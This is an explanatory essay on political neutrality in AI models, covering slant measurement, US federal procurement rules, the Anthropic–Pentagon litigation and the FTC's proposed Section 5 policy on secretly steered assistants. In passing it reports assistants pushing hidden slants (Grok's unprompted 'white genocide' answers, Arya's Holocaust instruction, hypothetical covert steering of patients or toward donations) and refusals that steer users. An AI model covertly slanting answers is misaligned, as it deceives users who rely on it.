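Neutrality can mean treating opposing requests alike, so that the assistant puts as much effort into an essay for ID laws as into one against them. It can also mean declining to take sides, so that a user who asks for the assistant's view gets the main arguments instead. Or it can mean that people on both sides consider the answers fair, which only a survey can establish.

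One assistant writes equally good essays for and against voter ID laws but replies "On balance, no" when asked for its opinion. It treats both sides' requests alike but still takes a side. Another declines to give an opinion but treats the two requests very differently, writing a stirring essay against the laws and filling the essay in favor with caveats about discrimination. A third avoids both faults, and its summary accurately mentions that proven cases of one voter impersonating another are very rare. Some supporters of ID laws will regard that sentence as slanted, but if the vendor deleted it to please them, the answer would leave out a relevant fact.

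The party assistant would fail all three tests if it worked properly.

### Scoring mirror-image requests

Only the first meaning lends itself to a cheap automatic test. A tester writes pairs of requests that differ in political direction, grades every answer, and compares the two grades in each pair. Anthropic published a test of this kind for its Claude models in November 2025, though it has since replaced those models. Suppose a grader gives each answer 0 to 5 points for how fully and willingly it does what the user asked:

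| Topic | Left-leaning request | Right-leaning request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter ID | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Gun control | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Immigration | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Taxes | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The differences add up to +1, so the average lean is a quarter of a point to the left, which looks negligible. The average gap is 1.25 points if the tester ignores the plus and minus signs. If a pair counts as even when its grades are within one point of each other, only half the pairs are even. The vendor could truthfully advertise the average lean while a critic published the share of even pairs. The results differ because the lean on immigration cancels out the lean on voter ID when the signs are kept.

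An assistant that refused all eight requests would get 0 on each and show no lean, so testers also have to report the grades as well as the lean. The two requests in each pair must also be truly comparable. An assistant should not defend the false claim that vaccines cause autism as readily as the true claim that they don't.

Testers with thousands of answers to grade often use another language model to grade them, which introduces that model's own errors. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to label the politics of news articles. The models frequently labeled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. A grader that makes these errors could make a balanced assistant look slanted or a slanted one look balanced. The same audit found that closed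 models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models whose weights anyone can download. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that alone doesn't show how much it would matter to a user.

Even the language of the test affects the result. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models chose between two options in 18 value dilemmas, first in Korean and then in English. The models' measured preferences moved by an average of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each model reversed two to six of its choices. The dilemmas were not about party politics, but an agency that serves the public in Spanish would still be unwise to rely on an English test.

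### What Americans perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured the third kind of neutrality by asking members of the public to judge models' answers. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans pairs of answers without the models' names. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 respondents made 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. They rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

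Respondents found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). A buyer should not use that ranking today, because it dates from May 2025 and the companies have since released several generations of models. The ranking also reflects respondents' impressions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted.

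The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, respondents found them more neutral, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models. This matters for purchasing because a vendor can add such an instruction to the system prompt of the version it sells to the government, at almost no cost and without changing its other products.

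### Whether neutrality is possible

Skeptics argue that no assistant can be neutral. An assistant answering a question about immigration has to call some immigrants "undocumented" or "illegal", or use a third term that both sides will dislike. Somebody must also decide which opinions count as the two sides. Public health insurance for everyone is near one end of the American debate and near the middle of the British one. Silence doesn't solve the problem either, because refusing to say whether slavery was wrong would itself be a shocking position.

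The usual reply is that neutrality comes in degrees. People can recognize a badly rigged electoral map even though nobody can draw a perfectly fair one. The experiment with the neutral instruction supports this reply, since a small change moved perceptions in the intended direction. Hall adds in Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the opposite, but both groups liked neutral answers best. So neutrality seems to be a target that American partisans can share, at least on the topics tested.

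An approximate measure of slant is good enough for an agency choosing between two products. Ending a contract based on such a measure is harder to justify, because the vendor needs to know in advance which test applies and what result counts as failure.

### The order and the memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

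1. Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate their answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model. The order makes an exception for judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

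The order's examples are all of left-leaning bias, such as an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Its general wording also covers right-leaning bias, and Gab's Arya, which is instructed to treat the Holocaust as exaggerated, would fail on truthfulness alone. The order applies only to government purchases and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, is a separate measure aimed at state AI laws.

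Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-26-04. It requires agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model, revise their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

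For every purchase, the vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of the model and its training, user guides, and a channel for complaints. None of these necessarily reveals a political standpoint. An agency that wants to know more may ask for system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to another company's model. It may also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. These would include changes made to meet China's value requirements and, if the provision is read literally, changes made to comply with a California law.

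In M-26-04, Vought mentions pairs of political prompts as one way to test for bias but sets no passing score. The memo addresses only a small part of Hall's complaint, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, that the administration's effort did not explain how to define or measure ideological bias.

Agencies should label a contract's neutrality terms as material to the vendor's eligibility and payment. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the executive order, the vendor then also pays the cost of removing the system, if it has had reasonable time to fix the problem. Labeling the terms "material" may also increase the vendor's risk under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false statements material to a federal payment can owe three times the government's loss, although courts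 don't treat a contract's label as conclusive.

National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops, are exempt, but Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. An assistant that helps the Pentagon's personnel office draft letters would not ordinarily be exempt.

### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, began with strict terms and later softened them. It published the first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), early in the year. By June a revised draft prohibited manipulation in favor of "ideological dogma". Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the draft listed ways such content might get in, including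 fine-tuning, system prompts and the reference texts an assistant searches. The list covers practically all the methods of customizing an assistant's values. In August, Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

GSA dropped most of this language from the final version. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs. The government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", among other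 things, and may suspend use of a model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's bill for removing the system cannot exceed 25% of the order affected.

The clause took effect on October 19. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that it covers chatbots and document tools that contain a language model, as well as models sold on their own. The clause probably doesn't meet all of M-26-04's requirements, because the memorandum still calls for contract terms on both truth and neutrality, and GSA's final wording mostly restates the truth principle. A careful agency would therefore add its own neutrality term.

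The Pentagon stayed closer to the order. On October 20, seven months after OMB's deadline for updated policies, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent buyers standard language for demanding documents from vendors and enforcing the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the language to the risk of the purchase. One office may therefore ask a vendor detailed questions about its system prompt, while another asks the same vendor for four routine documents.

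### A church assistant for hospital chaplains

The exception for judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user" could allow the government to buy openly customized assistants. Hall reads it as allowing a model to be biased if the user asks for the bias and can see it. To illustrate this, Hall built a prototype that gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. This is essentially the adjustable assistant, and it would probably satisfy the exception more easily than an assistant that guesses a user's politics from past conversations without saying so. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes its own assistant.

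Some of the text supports this reading. Elsewhere in the order, the White House says the second principle includes a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", and it lets vendors comply by disclosing system prompts or other documents. But the exception is attached only to the sentence about encoding judgments. The preceding sentence requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" without exception. An agency could reconcile the two sentences by concluding that an openly labeled standpoint does not "manipulate" anybody. A stricter agency could reject the product under the first sentence, however honest its label.

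Suppose a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wants to buy the church assistant, adapted to Lutheran doctrine, for its Lutheran chaplains. The rules apply because a federal agency is buying a language model and the hospital is not a national security system. They would not apply to a private Lutheran hospital spending its own money, or to a chaplain buying a personal subscription.

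It is unclear whether Lutheran doctrine counts as an "ideological judgment". Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions religion, and the order's examples all concern race, sex and gender. If doctrine doesn't count, only the duty of truthfulness applies. That duty is easy to meet when a chaplain asks what Lutherans teach about baptism, but it matters more when a chaplain asks what a dying Muslim patient's family may need, because an answer distorted by Lutheran assumptions would be factually wrong.

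If doctrine does count, the exception probably covers the chaplains, because they choose a product with "Lutheran" in its name and can read the statement of doctrine behind it. But if the system prompt also told the assistant to discourage patients from refusing life support, a chaplain could hardly guess that from the word "Lutheran", and the vendor would have to state it somewhere the chaplain could easily find. Sending the system prompt to the VA's purchasing office might satisfy the order's disclosure provision, but it would not by itself make the instruction accessible to the chaplain.

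The result would be different if the assistant ran on tablets at patients' bedsides, because the patients would then be the end users, and many of them would not be Lutheran or would not have asked for a religious answer. A religious answer to a question about sleeping pills might also count as "unsolicited ideological content" under GSA's test. Vought allows agencies to demand more documents for public-facing assistants, and the VA should do so here. Patients' religious freedom would raise separate problems.

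The paperwork could be the hardest part for a small vendor. The acceptable use policy and model card come from the model developer, which may take little interest in a parish software company, and the vendor would also have to document its own changes. Vought tells agencies to take into account that companies further from the original developer have less information to offer.

### When a purchasing condition becomes punishment

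The dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department (which the administration calls the Department of War) tested how far a buyer's freedom extends, though it concerned how Claude could be used rather than whether its answers were slanted. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded a right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused and publicly explained why.

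On February 27, 2026, the president called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

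Anthropic sued in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it won on most of its claims, including its free speech claim. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied the usual test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

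Lin did not accept the department's argument that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. An internal memorandum attributed the increased risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, with the designation already signed, the department's negotiator wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

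Lin also distinguished a government's power as a buyer from its power to govern. Courts give the government more, but not unlimited, leeway as a buyer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a county could not end a trash hauler's contract for criticizing county officials unless the county's interests as a contracting party outweighed the hauler's right to speak. Lin found that a permanent ban across all agencies, combined with a boycott by private contractors, went well beyond a buyer's power. Anthropic would also have won under the more lenient test. But the department remained "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the ruling did not prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

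The second court, the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one on September 25 to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a different statute, passed in 2018. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that Hegseth had broken neither that law nor the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive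 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

If Lin's reasoning survives, most neutrality conditions should be safe, because an agency that rejects a model for failing a paired-prompt test is judging the product. If the agency instead rejects the model because its maker's chief executive criticized the president, the maker has an argument under *Umbehr* that it was rejected for speech, even if the agency only declined to renew a contract. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes that argument harder to win when officials can cite national security.

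A condition that also covered a vendor's other products would be more legally doubtful. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required private groups to adopt the government's view on prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS. The government could decide what its money paid for but could not use it to control what the groups said elsewhere. By the same logic, the VA could insist on a neutral assistant for its own staff but could not require the vendor to stop selling the party assistant to a political party.

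Executive Order 14319 comes close to this line in requiring agencies to buy only models "developed" under its principles, because a developer often trains one model for all its customers. A large company can avoid much of the problem by building a separate government version, as Anthropic did with its Claude Gov models. A small vendor that cannot afford two versions might remove a standpoint from its only product to keep a federal customer, and its private customers would lose that standpoint too.

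## When an undisclosed slant deceives customers

Private customers have no federal neutrality clause to enforce. If a company slants its assistant without telling users, their main protection in the United States is consumer law, above all Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 does not prohibit slant itself, so the same slant can be lawful in one product and deceptive in another, depending on what the vendor told its customers.

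Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce Section 5, so a disappointed user cannot sue under it. The FTC also has little authority over genuine non-profits. It usually cannot act against a church that runs the church assistant for its own parishioners or a political party that offers an assistant to voters, but it can act against the companies that built and sold the software.

### The three elements of deception

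Since 1983, the FTC has treated a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The agency need not show that any particular customer was fooled, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out. It also need not prove a bad motive.

Claims can be express or implied. "Our assistant takes no side in politics" is express, while a logo of evenly balanced scales might imply the same thing. If an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement, the FTC can rely on its own reading. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey of people who saw the advertisement. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and that implied claims about central qualities such as performance or safety are too. It has promised "special caution" for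 other implied claims, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). Sayyed ran the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021.

Puffery is exempt. The word covers boasts that ordinary people don't take literally, such as "the best coffee in town".

### Claims about an assistant and statements by it

A vendor that advertises the church assistant as answering only from Lutheran texts is making a claim about its product. If the assistant tells a parishioner that Martin Luther was born in 1490 instead of 1483, the error is in the product's content. Section 5 applies much more readily to false claims about a product than to false content.

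The FTC's AI cases have mostly followed this line. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. It also acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it had been 53% accurate in tests on general text.

The distinction between a product's content and the claims used to sell it is older than AI. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a free-market think tank, describes an FTC case against Agora Financial, the publisher of a book on diabetes. In 2020 a federal court declined to decide whether the book's medical advice was sound, but it found two claims in the advertising actionable. Agora had said that its program had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it did. It had also said that science had proved the program could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although there was no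 evidence of any such testing.

Claims of fairness are harder to separate from content. In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because nobody could evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news. Szóka and colleagues also quote the 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana*, whose publisher promised articles free of political and religious bias "of any kind", and they think the FTC could not have enforced that promise either. This seems too strong. If the publisher had told its editors in a memo to favor one party, the FTC could have proved the promise false without evaluating the articles.

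### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

The commission approved the resulting nine-page proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, by two votes to none. In the FTC's announcement (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers to report "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The public comment period closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on August 31, and no final version appears to have followed.

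Even a final version of the policy statement would create no new duties. It would tell companies how the FTC intends to use a law that already binds them. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. Agencies don't usually ask for comments on one.

The FTC argues that because AI companies advertise their assistants as accurate and useful, users expect an honest attempt at the best answer. In its view, a company that secretly steers its assistant towards some other aim breaks that promise. The company can avoid liability by telling users about the other aim, but only if the notice is prominent and lasting. Civil liberties groups and free-market think tanks, which often disagree about regulation, attacked every step of this argument.

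### What the advertising promises

According to the FTC, the industry has told customers, directly or by implication, that its products try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing behind this claim. Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion".

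Szóka and colleagues object that this is puffery, because nobody can measure whether a chatbot is truth-seeking. They rely on *Prager University v. Google*, in which the appeals court also rejected a false advertising claim because YouTube's statement that "everyone deserves to have a voice" was too vague to be false. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) adds that the slogans for Grok and Claude differ and that customers choose between the products partly on that basis, so it is odd to derive a single industry-wide promise from those slogans.

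These objections work well against slogans but less well against specific commitments. An investigator could check OpenAI's *Model Spec* pledge about objectivity, for example, by reading ChatGPT's system messages. The FTC would still have to show that the pledge reached ordinary customers in some form, because it couldn't have misled them otherwise, and few of them have read the *Model Spec*.

### What users expect

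The FTC's main evidence about users is that they accept answers without further fact-checking over 90% of the time. The figure comes from a *Forbes* column about research by Anthropic, which found that 8.7% of users check facts that matter in their conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues suggest that the rest may be busy or lazy. Sayyed makes the better point that the figure may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about a model's training. Patients, for example, rely on doctors without assuming that doctors have no opinions.

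The FTC also concedes that assistants usually pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this, so it has to explain which hidden aims violate those expectations. It could gather evidence by surveying users, or by using its power to order companies to file reports, as Sayyed recommends.

A deeper difficulty is that many questions have no single accurate answer. Accuracy is clear for a program that reads medical scans, because its output can be checked against known diagnoses, but much less clear for marriage advice or a persuasive essay on immigration. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that there is no neutral original beneath a slanted assistant. After its first round of training, a model only continues text, and turning it into a useful assistant means choosing which answers to reward.

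Sayyed proposes to save the theory by limiting the FTC to verifiable claims, such as a claim that a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources the company named, or left out data the company promised not to use. The FTC would not pursue companies over the viewpoint of advice or essays. This narrower theory would still cover a vendor who lied about a system prompt, and it seems much easier to defend in court.

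### Steering, error and silence

The FTC's leading example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices". According to Sayyed, the FTC's only cited evidence that companies do this is a news report about one Anthropic employee's remarks.

The FTC does not count hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits, as deception in themselves. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company can still violate Section 5 by misrepresenting how often they happen. For example, a vendor does not deceive anyone merely because its church assistant once invents a Bible verse, but it does if it advertised that the assistant never invents them.

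So the FTC would have to prove that a vendor slanted its answers by design, but the vendor's motive wouldn't matter. A vendor that slants answers to please a governor is in the same position as one that slants them to please its own staff. The theory doesn't cover unintended slant from training data, unless the vendor claimed to have removed it.

The line between deliberate design and forbidden steering is vague. The FTC admits in a footnote that it "may be difficult to draw" and offers one clear case, a system forced to put a single ideological objective above all others. Hardly any vendor does anything that crude. Sayyed also objects that the FTC's examples all concern aims associated with the left, such as "equity", and that the FTC exempts undisclosed limits for cybersecurity without explaining why. Hidden safety refusals also steer the users who run into them.

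Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suspect that politics explains the pattern. They point out that the FTC took no action against xAI after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated topics. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, but whoever made the change, the episode fits the FTC's theory at least as well as the example in the agency's proposal.

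An older decision, *International Harvester* (1984), is a bigger obstacle for the FTC than any of this. The case concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel at a driver who loosened the fuel cap. The manufacturer knew of the danger and for years gave owners no effective warning, but the FTC held that its silence was not deceptive. Half-truths are deceptive, as is silence about a defect that makes a product unfit for its ordinary use. Pure omissions are not, because buyers hold countless mistaken beliefs about any product and a seller cannot be expected to correct them all. The FTC instead found the company's conduct unfair, since people had suffered terrible burns.

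This makes the first step of the FTC's argument crucial. If "truth-seeking" is a real promise, failing to disclose a slant makes it a half-truth. If it is puffery, the FTC is left with little more than the seller's silence, which *International Harvester* mostly protects. The FTC could still argue that people assume any assistant is even-handed, but it would need proof. In *Leonard Porter* (1976), it dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that tourists took them for native handicrafts.

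Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In its proposal, the FTC takes no position on this question. A slanted answer that led someone to refuse urgent medical treatment might be unfair, but one that merely annoyed a conservative or a socialist almost certainly would not be.

### Disclosure and the free speech objection

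The FTC would not accept a disclosure buried in the terms of service, or one that appears once and is then contradicted by advertising. The more an assistant departs from what people would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. The word "Lutheran" in a product's name is probably enough disclosure for answers about baptism, but a general assistant that favors one party's tax policy might need a label on every screen.

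Commenters reply that this compels speech. The government can generally make advertisers disclose only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and political bias in AI is controversial. Szóka and colleagues object in particular to making a company announce that its product is not designed to give the best answer, since the company presumably believes its choices improve the answers. Sayyed sees less of a problem if companies may describe their aims in their own words.

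Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts. The text already exists, so publishing it would not force a company to take a position. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favored some transparency of this kind. Journalists and competitors would probably read the prompts more than customers would, and publishing them would not expose a slant that comes from fine-tuning.

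Critics also raise a broader free speech objection. Szóka and colleagues say the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity", and that doing so would make it a judge of balance in the way *Moody v. NetChoice* forbids. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, compare assistants to video games. Some games promote political values, and nobody thinks their makers deceive customers by not disclosing this on the box.

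The FTC would probably argue, as Arnold & Porter expects, that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. This argument is convincing when documents prove the deception. If an advertisement promises "no political instructions" and the system prompt contains one, a court can compare the two texts without deciding whether any of the assistant's answers about taxes was fair. The argument is much weaker if the FTC has only the assistant's answers and a belief that they lean left.

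FDD, a foreign policy think tank, agreed with the proposal in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue, because Americans now use them for financial, legal and medical questions, but it thought the proposal incomplete. Sayyed also endorses the proposal's basic premises that AI is not exempt from Section 5 and that fine print does not cure a misleading headline.

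### The claim that Section 5 overrides state anti-bias laws

State legislatures have tried to stop AI systems from treating people unequally. The FTC worries that developers who fear liability under such laws will adjust their models' outputs to even out results between groups and hide the adjustment, which would deceive customers. The agency concludes that federal law preempts state laws to the extent that they require such deception. Its main example is Colorado's revised AI statute, which covers automated tools used in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans.

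Obeying a state law is no defense for a company that misleads its customers, and the critics accept that. The claim that federal law preempts the state law is much larger, because preemption normally requires either that a company cannot obey both laws or that the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve.

A company can usually obey both a state anti-bias law and the federal ban on deception. Suppose a state required vendors to check an assistant's summaries of job applications for racial bias. The vendor could adjust the summaries and print above each one, "We adjust these summaries to comply with state anti-discrimination law." That would satisfy the state without misleading employers about what they were reading. Sayyed argues from the FTC's own premises that the deception lies in the gap between promise and product, so a disclosure that closes the gap also removes the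 conflict. The two laws would conflict if a state ordered the adjustment and also forbade the vendor to mention it. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception.

Opponents also deny that an adjustment makes outputs less accurate. The ACLU (2026) gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively. Correcting for that would presumably help an employer looking for the best candidate. The ACLU also argues that people expect products to obey discrimination law, citing a British survey in which 91% said AI systems should treat people fairly. The survey is weak evidence because it measured what people want from AI rather than what they think they are getting.

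The FTC's better argument would be that state anti-bias laws are an obstacle to its work against deception because they push developers into many small changes that they cannot easily explain to users, which makes hidden distortion more likely even if no law demands it. Arnold & Porter raise this possibility. But under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a court would decide for itself whether a state law is an obstacle, rather than accept the agency's bare assertion. The only preemption case the FTC cites, *Schneidewind* (1988), involved natural gas companies whose rates and facilities Congress had placed under comprehensive federal control. Section 5 is a general ban on deception and gives the FTC no such control over AI design.

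Some critics share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer count more than 1,800 AI-related bills pending in the United States, most of them in the states, and fear that the strictest state will set the rules for everyone. But they think the matter is for Congress to settle.

### Missouri's letters

A year before the FTC's proposal, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried a similar theory under state law. A conservative website had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some put Donald Trump last. In July 2025 Bailey wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, suggesting that a company may be breaking the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's counterpart to Section 5, if it presents its chatbot as a neutral source of facts and the chatbot then produces such a ranking. He demanded internal records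 on how the companies shape their chatbots' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

This had serious gaps as a deception case. The chatbots were asked for an opinion, and no test can show that a ranking of presidents is false. The companies' advertising was no more specific than the slogans the FTC later quoted. The letters contained no evidence that anyone had instructed a chatbot to rank Trump last, and a single answer from each chatbot could not provide it. The internal records might have provided it, but an attorney general who demands them because of a political opinion invites the free speech objection that Genevieve Lakier raised at the time.

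Bailey left in September 2025 for a senior post at the FBI. No lawsuit over the rankings appears to have followed.

### An openly Lutheran assistant and a secretly slanted one

The church assistant is fairly safe if its vendor calls it "Lutheran", publishes the statement of doctrine behind it and advertises nothing broader. Parishioners who hear that baptism saves are then getting what the name led them to expect. The risk comes from later changes. For example, if a school buys the assistant, renames it "Homework Helper" and drops the statement of doctrine, pupils and parents no longer have any warning of its slant. The vendor could reduce its exposure by requiring customers to keep the label. But the label would not disclose an instruction to steer conversations toward donations, which would be a separate secret and probably a material one.

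A general assistant advertised as giving "balanced answers on politics" would meet all three elements of deception if its system prompt told it to present one party's tax plans favorably. The claim is express, the instruction contradicts it, and the FTC can presume that an express claim matters to customers. The FTC may not need that presumption, because the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall suggests that slant affects people's choice of product. Republicans in the survey reported modestly more interest in using models after the researchers had told the models to be neutral.

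If the vendor had advertised the same assistant only as "your brilliant friend", the case would be weak because of the rules on puffery and pure omission. If the lean came from training data rather than such an instruction, "balanced" could still be a false claim, but the FTC would have to prove the imbalance from the answers themselves. It would face all the difficulties of measuring neutrality and would be judging content, which Muris declined to do with Fox News.

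### An assistant sold as faithful

A vendor might instead sell the church assistant as faithful to Lutheran teaching when it often is not. American courts refuse to judge religious doctrine, so the FTC could hardly prove that an answer about grace contradicted Lutheran teaching. But many claims in religious advertising are not about doctrine.

| Advertising claim | How the FTC could check it | Likely result if the claim is untrue |
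|---|---|---|
| "Answers only from our church's documents" | Read the software's settings and request logs | Deceptive |
| "Pastors review every topic" | Ask for the records of the reviews | Deceptive |
| "Quotes the catechism correctly 98% of the time" | Compare a sample of quotations with the printed text | Deceptive, as with Workado's detector |
| "Faithful to Scripture" | Decide what Scripture means | Probably no case |

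A careless vendor can easily overstate how closely its assistant keeps to a customer's documents. Gloo, for example, does not promise that every answer will stay within a customer's own texts. A vendor that builds on such a platform and says its answers come "only" from one church's documents promises more than its supplier does.

There is little published evidence on how faithful religious assistants are to the teachings they promise to follow. The National Catholic Reporter's complaint about Magisterium AI is based on particular answers, and the benchmark that Baylor and its partner universities announced in 2026 covers how AI models handle religion across faiths, not whether one vendor kept its promise. A church could run a better test by writing 200 questions with the answers it accepts, putting them to the assistant several times, and publishing the share of wrong answers. If a vendor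 advertised the result, the FTC could check that claim without asking a judge to decide any theological questions.

### European and British law

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats false claims much as Section 5 does. A trader may not mislead the average consumer about a product's main characteristics if this is likely to lead the consumer to make a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have made. The directive also allows obvious exaggeration.

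It is stricter about omissions and has no general exception for pure omissions like the one in *International Harvester*. A trader must not leave out material information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed decision. A regulator could therefore act against the secretly slanted assistant even if its vendor had advertised it only as "your brilliant friend", but the regulator would have to show that users needed to know about the slant to make an informed choice. It would also have to apply the rule consistently with the right to free expression, which would matter more for the assistant's opinions than for a notice about its instructions.

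European regulators may also be stricter about hallucinations. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which enforces these rules, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to better warnings. Under the FTC's proposal, the agency would act against a company in that situation only if the company had misrepresented the problem.

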